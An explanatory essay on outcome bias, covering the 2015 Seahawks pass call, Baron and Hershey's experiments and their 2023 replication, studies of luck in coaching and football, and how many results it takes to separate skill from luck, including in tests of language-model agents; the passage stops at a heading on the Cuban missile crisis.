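# Outcome bias: grading strategic decisions by their results

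## When is it a mistake to judge a decision by its result?

Results are often good evidence about decisions, and judging a decision by its result is a mistake only when the result carries no new information about how good the decision was. Outcome bias is the habit of making this mistake, by rating a decision higher because it turned out well or lower because it turned out badly. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) found it in five experiments, and *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first of them with 692 people. The bias matters wherever people grade strategic choices afterwards, such as a negotiator's walkout or a policy recommendation. It also matters for language models, because developers can train them by rewarding results.

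### A pass from the one-yard line

On 1 February 2015 the Seattle Seahawks were losing the Super Bowl, the final of the American professional football season, to the New England Patriots 28–24. They had 26 seconds left, the ball one yard from the goal line, and up to three more attempts to carry or throw it across for a winning touchdown. They also had Marshawn Lynch, one of the best short-distance runners in the sport, who had just gained four yards. Their coaches called a pass. Malcolm Butler, a Patriots defender, intercepted it and Seattle lost. Many commentators called it the worst play call in Super Bowl history.

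The reason for passing was the clock. After a failed run the clock keeps going, and Seattle would have had to spend its only timeout to stop it. An incomplete pass stops the clock for free. Anderson (2026), in *Should the Seahawks Have Run?*, put this into a small model that looks ahead through the remaining plays, with plausible probabilities rather than ones estimated from data. A run scores 60% of the time, fails harmlessly 35% and loses the ball 5%. A pass scores 45% of the time, falls incomplete 40%, goes to the other side 5%, and ends in a tackle of the passer 10%. After a failed run or a tackled passer, Seattle has no timeout and a 69% chance of still winning. After an incomplete pass it keeps the timeout and has an 81% chance. So:

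Run: 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.69 = 84.15%

Pass: 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.81 + 0.10 × 0.69 = 84.30%

*In Partial Defense of the Seahawks' Play Calling*, posted by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy the day after the game, reached the same tiny margin from different assumptions. It gave Lynch an 85% chance of scoring on each run and the pass a 1% chance of interception, and found that passing first and then running twice wins 97.90% of the time, against 97.75% for two runs. It also found that running first and passing second would have been better still, so it defended the call as reasonable without claiming that it was right. An article in Communications of the ACM claimed that the call was right, but its decision tree leaves out interceptions and fumbles. The tree therefore explains why a coach would want to save the timeout, but not whether saving it was worth the risk.

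In Anderson's model, the run becomes the better play once the chance of interception is high enough. Anderson puts that threshold at 7 to 8%, though it is just above 5% according to the model's figures. Goldner (2015), in *There Was a 3.1% Chance of an Interception*, looked at all plays from the one-yard line over fifteen seasons and concluded that the play-calling was not ideal but not that bad either. At an interception rate of 3%, the pass is better by about one percentage point in Anderson's model. This suggests that the pass was about as good a call as the run.

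*Decision quality* is how good a choice was, given what the decision maker could know at the time. The *result* is how things ended. *Luck* is the part of the result that the decision maker could neither foresee nor control. Seattle's coaches could foresee that an interception was possible, but not that it would happen on this throw. The *expected value* of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the expected value of the pass in Anderson's model is 0.843. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened if Seattle had chosen the other option, which nobody observed. Critics who said that Lynch would have scored were comparing a real interception with an imagined touchdown. Communications of the ACM pointed out that the Patriots had already stopped him for no gain twice in similar situations in that game.

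Pete Carroll, Seattle's head coach, distinguished the call from its result in an interview that The Conversation quoted: "It was the worst result of a call ever."

Outcome bias is easy to confuse with *hindsight bias*, which is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was after it has happened. Baron and Hershey credit Baruch Fischhoff with demonstrating hindsight bias in 1975. He told people how a story had ended and asked them what probability others who didn't know the ending would give to it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities such people actually gave. A football fan shows hindsight bias by insisting after the interception that it had a 30% chance of happening, and outcome bias by accepting that the chance was about 3% but still marking the coaches down because it happened. The two can act together, since an inflated probability also makes the decision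 look worse. Writing down the odds in advance should help against hindsight bias, but it doesn't help when a judge accepts those odds and still penalizes the decision for bad luck.

### Who knew what

Baron and Hershey sort information about possible outcomes and their probabilities by who has it. *Actor Information* is what only the decision maker knew when choosing. *Judge Information* is what only the judge knows when judging, which normally includes the result. *Joint Information* is what both know. In the football case, the score, the clock and the remaining timeout were Joint Information for anyone watching. Whatever the coaches knew from practice about this pass was Actor Information, and the interception was Judge Information.

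A result has no direct bearing on decision quality, because the actor could not have used it, but it can be indirect evidence about Actor Information. Suppose a nurse leaves a bed rail down and the patient falls out, a case Baron and Hershey take from earlier research on how people judge nurses. The fall makes it more likely that the patient was drowsy or had been sleeping fitfully, and the nurse could have noticed either. A supervisor who was not on the ward therefore has some reason to think worse of the nurse's decision. But if the supervisor knows that the patient was alert and calm, and that the nurse had nothing else to go on, the fall doesn't help the supervisor judge whether leaving the rail down was a reasonable risk.

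Baron and Hershey accept that when someone judging a decision knows only its result, a bad result is a reasonable first sign of a bad decision. Their example is a space-shuttle accident. Governments set up commissions of inquiry into disasters but seldom into successes.

Results can also be useful for making the next decision. Drawing a red card from a deck of unknown composition is a reason to expect more red cards from that deck, but drawing one from an ordinary shuffled deck and putting it back doesn't change the odds for the next draw. The card doesn't change how good the original choice of deck was in either case.

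To demonstrate outcome bias, an experimenter therefore has to give the judge everything relevant that the actor knew, and then see whether the result still changes the rating. Showing that people pay attention to results is not enough.

### The careful and the careless adviser

A small calculation makes the size of the legitimate effect visible. Suppose that an adviser is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that the judge cannot see which. Careful advisers succeed 80% of the time and careless ones 50%. Picture 200 such advisers, 100 of each kind, who each give one piece of advice. On average 20 of the careful advisers fail and 50 of the careless ones do, so careful advisers make up 20 of the 70 failures, or 29%. They make up 80 of the 130 successes, or 62%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answers:

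P(careful, after a failure) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.29

P(careful, after a success) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.62

An unbiased judge who started at 50% should therefore think noticeably worse of the adviser after one failure and somewhat better after one success.

If the judge already knows that the adviser was careful, the starting probability is 1 instead of 0.5. The careless term drops out, and the formula gives 1 whether the result is a failure or a success. An adviser who fails in this case is one of the 20 careful ones who were unlucky, and marking that adviser down is purely outcome bias.

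Most real judges know something, but not everything, about how a decision was made. If the adviser's notes leave a judge 95% sure that the work was careful, one failure should lower that to about 88%. A judge who knows only the result can still overreact. If they started at 50%, one failure should lower their confidence to 29%, so falling to 10% is far too much. Baron and Hershey suspect that people do overreact this way, giving results too much weight even when they deserve some.

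Even someone who applies Bayes' rule perfectly will often be wrong about individual advisers. A firm that dismissed everyone who failed once would lose 20 careful advisers and keep 50 careless ones. These errors come from noise in the results rather than bias in the judge, and more results per adviser would reduce them. Paying advisers by results may also change the risks they choose to take, even if every judge is unbiased.

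### When the judge has the facts but not the verdict

The calculation assumed the judge knew that the decision was careful, which judges rarely know in real cases. A judge may have every fact that the actor had and still be unsure what those facts supported. In *Rationality in Hindsight*, Bronfman argues that the result is then some evidence of what they supported. In Bronfman's example, a follower of a fictional basketball star tries to predict whether the star will choose Cleveland or Miami. The follower weighs the salary, loyalty to a home town and the chance of a championship, and is fairly confident, but not certain, that this evidence makes Cleveland more likely. The star picks Miami. In Bronfman's view, this gives the follower some evidence that Miami was the rational thing to expect all along.

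Bronfman treats "it was rational to expect Cleveland" as a hypothesis. Someone who assumes it is true should be more confident of Cleveland than someone who assumes it is false, much as a layman should lean towards the view of a lawyer who has read the same documents and reasons better about them. Hypotheses gain support when the things they led us to expect happen, and lose it when those things don't happen. Bronfman sees no special reason to exempt hypotheses about rationality.

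It seems that a prediction about a player should take into account how well one has weighed the facts about the player, as well as the facts themselves. Bronfman defends this with the example of a drug that ruins people's reasoning in 99% of trials without their noticing. Someone who learns that they took it before reaching a conclusion should become less confident in that conclusion, even if their reasoning happened to be flawless.

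This looks right, and it complicates the football case. Suppose a viewer thinks the evidence before the throw was equally likely to support an interception chance of 3% or 8%. After the interception, the viewer should assign a probability of 8/(3 + 8), or about 73%, to the higher figure, at which a run gives Seattle the better chance of winning in Anderson's model. A viewer who initially gave the higher figure only a 10% probability should raise that to about 23%. So people who were unsure of the odds could fairly think somewhat worse of the call after seeing it fail, but not that it was terrible, because even at 8% the pass lowers Seattle's chance of winning by only 1.3 percentage points.

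Results are therefore irrelevant only to a judge who knows both what the actor knew and how good the choice was given that information. A judge can come close to knowing this about a bet on a fair roulette wheel, but usually not about a foreign-policy decision.

### The case for judging by results

Grading a decision by its result takes little effort. The alternative, *process grading*, rates the information, reasoning and choice instead, so someone has to reconstruct what the actor knew and then judge it competently. When several analysts graded a single football play this way, they had to assume most of their probabilities and still disagreed about the best sequence of plays, though the result was already on the scoreboard. *Outcome rewards*, which depend only on how a case or episode ended, are attractive for the same reason in *reinforcement learning*, the kind of training that makes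 a model's rewarded behaviour more likely.

Judging decisions by their results also makes failures harder to excuse. Bronfman observes that people whose predictions fail may insist that they read the evidence correctly and that something unlikely then happened. They are sometimes right, but someone evaluating decisions who always accepted this explanation could never learn from anyone's record.

Baron and Hershey think judging by results is most useful when the actor knows much that the judge doesn't, especially when actors have a motive to deceive their evaluators. In the adviser example, if careless advisers can write notes that look exactly like those of careful ones, reading the notes leaves the probability that the adviser is careful at 50%. One failure still lowers it to 29%, because a careless adviser can fake the notes more easily than the success. Baron and Hershey also think it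 often makes sense to punish more severely when the consequences are worse, since the judge can seldom establish what the actor knew and the severity of the harm is a clue to the degree of negligence.

They consider the habit of judging by results relatively harmless in ordinary life, even when people apply it where they shouldn't. They worry about settings where a great deal depends on the judgment, such as malpractice suits and elections.

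Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when it is justified to judge a decision by its outcome. According to Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, they criticised studies in this area for failing to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias. That fits the position they took four years earlier, since a study cannot separate bias from fair inference if its judges lack the information the actor had.

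Lipshitz replied that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing "if A then B; B; therefore A". He added that researchers can study how people judge decisions by outcomes without first deciding whether it is a bias. He presumably had in mind the inference that because bad decisions tend to produce bad results, a decision with a bad result was probably bad. Whether that holds depends on how common bad decisions were to begin with. If half of all advisers are careless, an adviser who fails was probably careless. If 95 in 100 are careful, a failure still makes it more likely that the adviser was careless, but about 88% of those who fail were careful.

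## How strongly do people judge decisions by their results?

There is good evidence that people judge decisions by their results, but how much they do so depends heavily on the setting and on how researchers ask the question. In experiments, people given every fact a doctor had tend to rate the doctor's decision higher when the patient lives than when the patient dies. The difference is large for some written cases and small or absent for others. The bias is harder to measure outside the laboratory because real decisions seldom come with known odds, but economists have found it among basketball coaches and football managers by looking at results that depended on luck.

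### The bypass operation

Baron and Hershey began with 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania, who rated 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop work because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead, and the operation succeeds. Another case in the questionnaire was identical except that the operation failed and the man died.

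The students were told to rate the decision itself and the thinking behind it, on a scale from 3 to −3. A 3 meant the decision was clearly correct and its opposite inexcusable, a 1 meant it was correct but the opposite would also have been reasonable, and a 0 meant the two were equally good. The physician's decision averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. On average, then, the students thought operating was the better choice when the patient lived, but no better than not operating when he died.

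In seven pairs of cases that differed only in how they ended, students rated the successes an average of 0.70 points higher than the failures. The gap was widest, at more than a point, when a physician chose between two diagnostic tests that were equally good on the figures given. There was no gap when students judged whether a physician should have ordered a test too inaccurate to affect the treatment. Individual students rated the success higher in only 44% of the pairs, the failure higher in 9%, and both the same in 46%.

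Each student saw both endings, which could distort the result in either direction. Seeing the same case with two different endings might lead students to think the ending is supposed to matter. But many students said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which would hide some of the bias. Giving each person only one ending removes both problems.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* did this with the bypass case 35 years later. The researchers preregistered the study, which means that they put their hypotheses and planned analyses on record before collecting any data. Each of the 692 participants, whom they recruited online, read one of four versions, in which either the physician or the patient made the decision and the operation either succeeded or failed. The average ratings in the two studies were:

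| Who decided | Operation | 20 students, 1988 | 692 people, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Succeeded | 0.85 | 1.81 |
| Physician | Failed | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Patient | Succeeded | 1.00 | 1.76 |
| Patient | Failed | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Psychologists often express a difference like this as *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average. Dividing by the spread allows comparisons between studies that use different scales. For the 2023 ratings:

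Physician decides: d = (1.81 − 0.45) / 1.25 ≈ 1.1

Patient decides: d = (1.76 − 0.90) / 1.11 ≈ 0.77

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the ratings followed bell curves, a d of 1.1 would mean that someone who read about the success had a 78% chance of giving a higher rating than someone who read about the failure, and a d of 0.77 would mean a chance of about 71%. Without outcome bias, the chance would be 50%. These percentages are rough because ratings on a seven-point scale don't follow bell curves.

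The standard deviation of the ratings was 1.55 among people who read that the physician's operation had failed, nearly twice the 0.84 among those who read that it had succeeded. People agreed fairly well that a successful operation had been a good idea, but after a failure some marked the decision down severely and others seem to have hardly reacted.

A d of 1.1 should not be taken as the size of outcome bias in general, because it comes from a single scenario and everyone had to say whether the operation had succeeded before rating the decision. The researchers added that question to make sure people had read the case, but they acknowledge that it may have drawn extra attention to the outcome. The corresponding figures for the 1988 students, 0.53 and 0.21, come from people who saw both outcomes, so the larger figures in 2023 don't show that the bias has grown. Neither study had a group rate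 the decision without knowing the outcome, so they can't show whether success raises the rating, failure lowers it, or both.

### What people mean by a bad decision

In ordinary speech, a "bad decision" often just means one that turned out badly. Subjects who understood the phrase this way would have correctly answered a different question from the one the experimenters meant to ask.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their first experiment whether they ought to have taken the results into account. One was unsure. The other seven said no, but they had rated the successes higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, yet their ratings favoured the successes by 0.29 to 1.43 points. These students understood the question as intended and still gave biased answers, but a sample of eight is very small.

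In a later experiment, Baron and Hershey asked all 29 people the same question and counted only the ratings of those who said that results should not matter. They also asked subjects to forecast how competent the physician would be compared with others in the United States, supposedly to help patients choose a doctor. They used a forecast because it is harder to confuse with a description of how the case ended. They told subjects that hospital staff carried out the procedure and that the physician had no say in who did it, so that subjects would not treat a death as a sign of clumsy surgery.

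Successful decisions still scored 2.9 points higher on a scale from −30 to 30, and the physicians who made them scored 3.4 points higher for competence on a scale from 0 to 100. The 2.9-point gap is about 5% of the scale's length, compared with 12% in the first experiment. Another experiment used the same −30 to 30 scale and many of the same cases but kept everyone's ratings, and its gaps ranged from 3.5 to 5.0 points. Part of the effect probably comes from people who think results ought to count, although the instructions also differed in other ways.

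Some of those people gave reasons, and one wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions", as though luck were a lasting trait. If it were, results would be a sensible guide to choosing a doctor.

A minority of people in 1988 thought the outcome should count when judging a decision, but a large majority thought so in 2023. Participants in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* rated whether it should count from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"), and the average was about 4.3. Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), an effect size of d = 0.64.

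This group matters most for showing a bias that people themselves reject, but the evidence from it is weak. With 44 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08, or from a small effect to a very large one. The participants were also asked whether outcomes should count only after they had read the ending and rated the decision, and those who had read about a success were more likely to say yes. The people who said "no" after a success may therefore differ from those who said "no" after a failure in ways unrelated to bias.

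For everyone else in the replication, the effect may be partly outcome bias and partly a considered view that a decision includes its consequences. The experiment cannot separate the two, so the size of d does not show that these ratings are mistaken. That claim has to rest on the argument that the physician could not have known the outcome.

### Wheels and cards

Subjects may also have doubted the stated odds. On learning that the patient died, they could suspect that the operation was riskier than 8% for this man and that his physician should have noticed. Baron and Hershey told them that the physician knew nothing more, but medical decisions are rarely that simple, and the subjects may not have believed this.

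Baron and Hershey therefore turned to gambles. They told 40 people to assume that a fair roulette wheel decided every chance event and that the person choosing had no further information. In one case, a man could choose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On the scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Over four pairs of gambles like this one, ratings averaged 9.9 points higher after a win than after a loss.

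Bronfman's argument that a result can be evidence of what the known facts supported also does not apply to the wheel, because a judge who knows that the wheel is fair already knows the chance of winning. People can disagree about whether $200 for certain is better than a gamble worth $240 on average, but the result of one spin gives them no reason to change their minds.

The same subjects judged men who had turned the gamble down and then heard what it would have paid. Ratings of the decision to take the safe $200 averaged 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. Over four such pairs, the difference was 5.0 points, about half the effect of a result that actually happened. The man received $200 in both versions, so the ratings differed because of what the gamble would have paid. Investors can be judged in the same way, since anyone can look up the price of a share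 they decided not to buy.

In their last experiment, Baron and Hershey asked whom people would trust to choose for them. The subjects were 111 students in Baron's course on thinking and decision making, and each saw only one sequence of events. They imagined that another student was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20, and a black card would win nothing. Both students had checked that one deck was ordinary, with 26 red and 26 black cards, but the mix of colors in the other, a "mystery deck", was unknown. Before and after learning how the other student had done, the subjects said whether they would let that student make two more choices for them, at prices ranging from receiving $5 to paying $5.

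In one version, the other student starts with the mystery deck, draws a red card and wins. The card goes back into the deck, and the student switches to the ordinary deck and wins again. In another version, the student draws black from the mystery deck, switches to the ordinary deck and loses again. The student who lost twice made the better second choice. If every mixture of colours was equally likely at the start, switching raised that student's chance of drawing red from about one-third to one-half, but lowered the winner's from about two-thirds to one-half.

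The subjects' trust moved in the opposite direction. Of the 29 who saw the winner, 13 became more willing to hand over the choice and one became less willing. Of the 29 who saw the loser, three became more willing and 12 less. The pattern was similar when the other student began with the ordinary deck, which left nothing to learn before the second choice. In that case, a win made five people more willing and none less, while a loss made two more willing and eight less.

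This experiment answers most of the objections. No subject saw two endings or had reason to doubt the ordinary deck, and the subjects could say whom they would trust without interpreting the words "good decision". They could also have judged the other student apart from the results, using a valid argument about the mystery deck, although only a few noticed it. Missing that argument doesn't excuse the others, because anyone who thought the two students had chosen equally well should have trusted them equally. But the money was imaginary, and 67 of the 111 students did not change their answers.

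It is less clear why results have this influence. Baron and Hershey suggest that a result draws attention to the arguments it supports, so that a death makes the risk of surgery seem more important. They tested this by asking 41 people to rate the decisions and the importance of various arguments. The importance ratings changed with the outcome when a physician decided on surgery, but not when a patient did or when the decision concerned a diagnostic test, and Baron and Hershey could not explain the difference. Participants' explanations of their ratings of the physician in the replication offer another hint. After a failure, 29 raised ethical concerns, compared with 16 after a success. Many of them said that the patient should have made the choice, an objection that was equally valid before the operation.

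### A die roll and real money

Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, had people judge each other in a laboratory game with their own earnings at stake. One player, the principal, wins $6 if a die shows one of her winning numbers. She starts with one, and another player, the agent, can buy her up to four more at 50 cents each out of his own $13. Each extra number is worth $1 to her on average, so how many he buys is a fair measure of his effort on her behalf. She sees how many he bought and how the die landed, and can then reduce his earnings by up to $4, paying 25 cents for every dollar she takes away.

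The die isolates luck almost perfectly. Once the principal knows how many numbers the agent bought, she learns nothing more about him from the roll, so she should ignore it if she wants to punish laziness.

Brownback and Kuhn fitted a simple formula to 429 such decisions by 33 principals. An agent who bought nothing and whose principal lost could expect to forfeit $1.99. Each number he bought reduced this by $0.36, and a winning roll reduced it by $0.67. For an agent who bought two numbers, that comes to:

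After a losing roll: $1.99 − 2 × $0.36 = $1.27

After a winning roll: $1.27 − $0.67 = $0.60

A lucky roll therefore reduced an agent's punishment as much as buying almost two more numbers, or 1.4 standard deviations of effort. Brownback and Kuhn say that luck cut punishment by about a third, which is correct for an agent who made no effort, but the roll halves the punishment for the agent in this example.

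Principals also seemed to pay less attention to effort when they saw the roll. They cut the punishment by $0.36 for each number bought, while other principals, who had to decide before seeing the roll, cut it by $0.57. The evidence for this difference is weaker, since one at least as large would appear by chance about 8% of the time if hiding the roll had no effect.

A principal who has just lost $6 might punish out of disappointment, or because the agent now has more money than she does. Brownback and Kuhn checked this with 99 outsiders, who had no stake in the roll and less money than either player. The outsiders took $0.28 less from agents whose principals had won, against a starting figure of $1.06. A win reduced the punishment by as much as 1.4 extra numbers of effort. Neither disappointment nor a wish to catch up with the agent can explain this difference. The result also suggests that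 independent judges are not automatically fairer.

Brownback and Kuhn think that luck changes what people believe about the agent. They paid another 100 outsiders to look at one of an agent's 13 rounds and guess how many numbers the agent bought on average across all 13. A winning roll raised the guess by 0.16, even though the outsiders could see how many numbers the agent bought in that round. Seeing the agent buy one more number raised the guess by 0.46, so a winning roll had the same effect as buying about a third of a number more, compared with 1.4 numbers when outsiders set punishments. The comparison is rough because different people made the guesses and set the punishments, but the mistaken belief leaves a good deal of luck's effect on punishment unexplained.

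Habit may explain some of the bias. In most of life, effort is hidden and a bad result is a sign of low effort, and people may apply that rule to a game where it no longer holds. Hong and Henrich (2026), in *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*, report experiments in which people underestimated the role of chance and gave too much credit or blame to skill and effort. Brownback (2025), in *Outcome bias*, registered a follow-up experiment that varies how the game presents events outside the agent's control, which may show whether the bias depends on how easily people recognise those events as luck.

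The players' behaviour suggests that agents understood the bias better than principals did. When principals could choose whether to see the roll before punishing, about 90% looked if it was free, and 30% paid to look if it cost 25 cents. When agents controlled the information, they revealed 85% of winning rolls and 46% of losing ones. If revealing a winning roll cost 25 cents, 64% of agents still paid. Advisers who choose which of their results to publicise have the same incentive to show the good ones.

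The principals in this game could punish but not reward. *Good decision vs. good results* (2021) studies rewards in three experiments where an agent makes a risky investment on a principal's behalf. The principals knew exactly what the agents had decided, but the random result of the investment still strongly affected how they evaluated the agents and how much they paid them.

Findings from experiments of this kind vary. Brownback and Kuhn cite a 2003 study by McCabe and colleagues in which only intentions mattered, and one by Gurdal and colleagues in which results mattered less as rewarding or punishing became more expensive.

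### Coaches after close games

Lewis and Simmons (2019), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, list demonstrations of outcome bias in ethics, business, the military, finance, public safety and sport. The list shows that the bias is widespread but gives little evidence of its typical strength, since experiments that find nothing are less likely to be published and cited. Economists have also reported that luck affects elections and the fortunes of chief executives. Sport has the advantage of producing thousands of recorded scores, many of them close.

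*Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) compared what coaches in the NBA, the American professional basketball league, did after narrow wins and after narrow losses. A coach chooses five players to start each game, and changing them is a visible change of strategy. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, Price explains that comparing narrow wins with narrow losses isolates luck, because teams that win by one point and teams that lose by one point have nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after. The result of such a close game is therefore almost no evidence of which team is better.

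Using data from over 20,000 games, Price and his colleagues found that coaches were still 17% more likely to change the starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. According to BYU, the researchers' university, coaches changed it a quarter of the time after narrow wins and a third of the time after narrow losses, a relative increase of about 33%. The figures may differ because Price's measures the sudden drop between losing by one point and winning by one, while the university's covers narrow games in general. Most coaches kept the same starters even after a narrow loss.

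A second test uses free throws, the unopposed shots that a player takes after certain fouls. Coaches can influence how many free throws the other team gets, but they have little influence over how many go in. As Behavioral Scientist reports, a team takes about 25 free throws in a game and makes 75% of them on average. If the opponents make 80% instead of 70%, which is worth two or three points, the coach is about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. No team faces poor free-throw shooting game after game, as some would if their coaches had players foul the worst shooters. Bookmakers don't anticipate this luck, since the opponents' free-throw percentage is strongly correlated with the final margin but almost uncorrelated with the margin that bookmakers set beforehand.

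Half a percentage point is a small effect, and it shows how much the measured strength of outcome bias depends on the kind of luck involved. Losing a game by one point affects a coach's next decision far more than giving up two or three points to opponents' lucky shooting. This suggests that coaches react mainly to whether they won or lost, and only slightly to how well their opponents shot.

The coaches were judging their own choices, which Baron and Hershey had not studied. They may also have been considering how owners and fans would judge them. NBA teams often fire their coaches in the middle of a season, usually after losing, and a coach who changes nothing after a defeat may look complacent to the owner. Such a coach could know that the loss was bad luck and still change the line-up to protect his job. The bias would then be the owners' and fans'. The line-up data fit both this explanation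 and bias in the coaches themselves.

Which explanation is correct matters because the changes appear to hurt teams. According to BYU, the economists estimated that hasty adjustments lead to about one extra loss per team each season. This estimate depends on their model of how the old line-up would have performed, so it is less certain than the finding that coaches make the changes.

The pattern has held up well. In a 2011 version of the paper, Lefgren and colleagues found it among American football coaches, who revised their attacking strategy after narrow losses even when the defence was at fault. Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, confirmed the NBA result and found similar behaviour in the top women's professional league, in college basketball and in professional American football. They also found that the bias had weakened over time in some cases. Their data don't show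 whether coaches or their employers learned to ignore narrow results.

### Shots that hit the post

In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) compared football (soccer) players whose shots went in off the post with players who hit the post from a similar place on the pitch and did not score. When a shot hits the post, a tiny difference in where it strikes decides whether it bounces into the net or back into play. The players who did not score can therefore stand in for what would have happened if the scorers' shots had bounced out. According to The Conversation, the researchers collected more than 13,000 shots that hit the post.

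The method depends on the two groups having played equally well. Page, quoted by the University of Technology Sydney (2019), says their average performance did not differ significantly. But the players who scored got significantly more playing time in the next match, and journalists and fans rated them higher. "Significantly" here means that chance alone is unlikely to have produced the differences, not that they were large.

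These studies concern the execution of a shot more than the decision to take it, but the reasoning is the same, because the people judging rewarded something the player did not control. The ratings are less convincing evidence than the managers' team selections. A journalist who gives a scorer a higher mark may be describing how much the player contributed to the result, much as some people call a decision bad when they only mean that it turned out badly. A manager choosing next week's team needs to know who will play well.

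A manager could still have a good reason to prefer the scorer. Scoring may give players confidence that improves their next performance, or the crowd may expect to see the scorer again. The University of Technology Sydney also reports that a lucky goal helped the player more when it was critical to the match result. Some managers may have been reluctant to change a winning team, in which case they were rewarding everyone in it for the result, including the scorer.

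The goal also helped up-and-coming players more than established ones. Managers should respond this way to real evidence of ability, because they have more left to learn about a newcomer. The pattern suggests that they were treating a lucky bounce as evidence of skill.

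## How many results does it take to tell good judgment from luck?

Even a judge with no outcome bias needs a long record to tell a good adviser from a lucky one, because luck affects results. Suppose one adviser succeeds in 60% of cases and another in 50%. Each needs about 133 independent cases before the better adviser has a 95% chance of having more successes. If the better one succeeds in only 55% of cases, each needs about 540. Few people who advise on strategy collect that many results.

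### Where the 133 comes from

After one case each, the better adviser is ahead only if she succeeds and the other fails:

Ahead: 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%

Behind: 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%

Level: 100% − 30% − 20% = 50%

After ten cases each, the stronger adviser is ahead 59% of the time, behind 25% and tied 16%. A firm that promoted whoever was ahead at that point would pick the weaker adviser at least a quarter of the time.

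To find how many cases are enough, count each success as 1 and each failure as 0. A single result then has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The success rate over n independent cases has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If the two advisers' records are also independent of each other, the variance of the difference between them is the sum of the two variances:

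Variance of the difference = (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / n = 0.49 / n

Standard deviation = 0.7 / √n

The average difference stays at 0.1 however many cases there are, while the spread around it shrinks. With many cases the difference roughly follows a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies above the point 1.645 standard deviations below its middle. The better adviser therefore has a 95% chance of being ahead when 0.1 equals 1.645 standard deviations:

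n = (1.645 × 0.7 / 0.1)² ≈ 133

For 55% against 50%, the same steps give 1.645² × 0.4975 / 0.05² ≈ 540 cases. Halving the gap in skill roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

This standard is lenient. The better adviser has a good chance of leading, but a judge who sees a lead can't yet conclude that the two differ in skill. Each adviser would need about 385 cases for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level.

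Forecasting tournaments have the same problem. In *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025), a forecaster gives probabilities that are off by 10 percentage points on events that are really 50–50. Over 100 questions, this forecaster has a 16% chance of outscoring someone who knows the true probabilities, and over 400 questions a 2% chance. MacKay won a University of York tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup, beating the runner-up's average score by 0.002, but concludes that the win was probably luck. By MacKay's rule of thumb, the margin must be about 0.02 before it is nearly certain that the winner is the best forecaster.

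Tests of AI agents can also produce too few results to tell skill from luck, even though a computer can replay a game as often as the budget allows. In *Cattle Trade* (2026), a game that tests how language models bluff, bid and bargain, one model played only 14 games and won 36% of them. The standard error of that win rate is about 13 percentage points, so the model could be one of the better players or one of the worse.

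### Why strategic decisions are harder to judge

Someone who gives four major pieces of advice a year needs 33 years to reach 133 cases. If each result takes five years to arrive, the last one comes in year 38. The adviser's skill will have changed by then, and the early results will be weak evidence of how good the adviser is now.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, which strategic decisions often aren't. A recession or a change of government can spoil many projects at once. If any two of an adviser's results have a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho), the variance of the success rate becomes:

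p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

With a correlation of only 0.05, 133 cases carry as much information as 17 or 18 independent ones. No number of cases can carry more information than 1/0.05 = 20 independent ones. If each adviser faces separate shocks of this kind, the better one ends up ahead only about 74% of the time, however long the judge waits. The comparison is more reliable when both advisers work through the same recession, because some of its effect cancels out.

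A fall in the stock market is a clear example of a shared shock. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had six language models trade American shares in simulations of three past periods, with 91 runs in total. In 2022 a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index lost 18.6%, and each of the six models lost less than that on average. They did so because they kept much of their money in cash while the market fell, not because they picked better shares.

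Each run produced about a year of daily returns. After Wang removed the effects of the market and of broad investment styles, the remaining return typically had a standard error of about 7 percentage points a year. An agent would have to earn about 14 points a year more than those effects explain before its result stood out from luck. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices, ended 5.2 points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart, so a single run can't rank most of them.

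Results also don't show what would have happened with a different adviser. If a peace agreement holds, the mediator gets credit for a success, but the agreement might have held under any mediator. Advisers who receive easy cases will look better than they are, and governments may well give the hardest cases to the people they trust most. Collecting more cases doesn't fix this, because differences in difficulty would still affect the records after luck had averaged out.

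### The Cuban missile crisis

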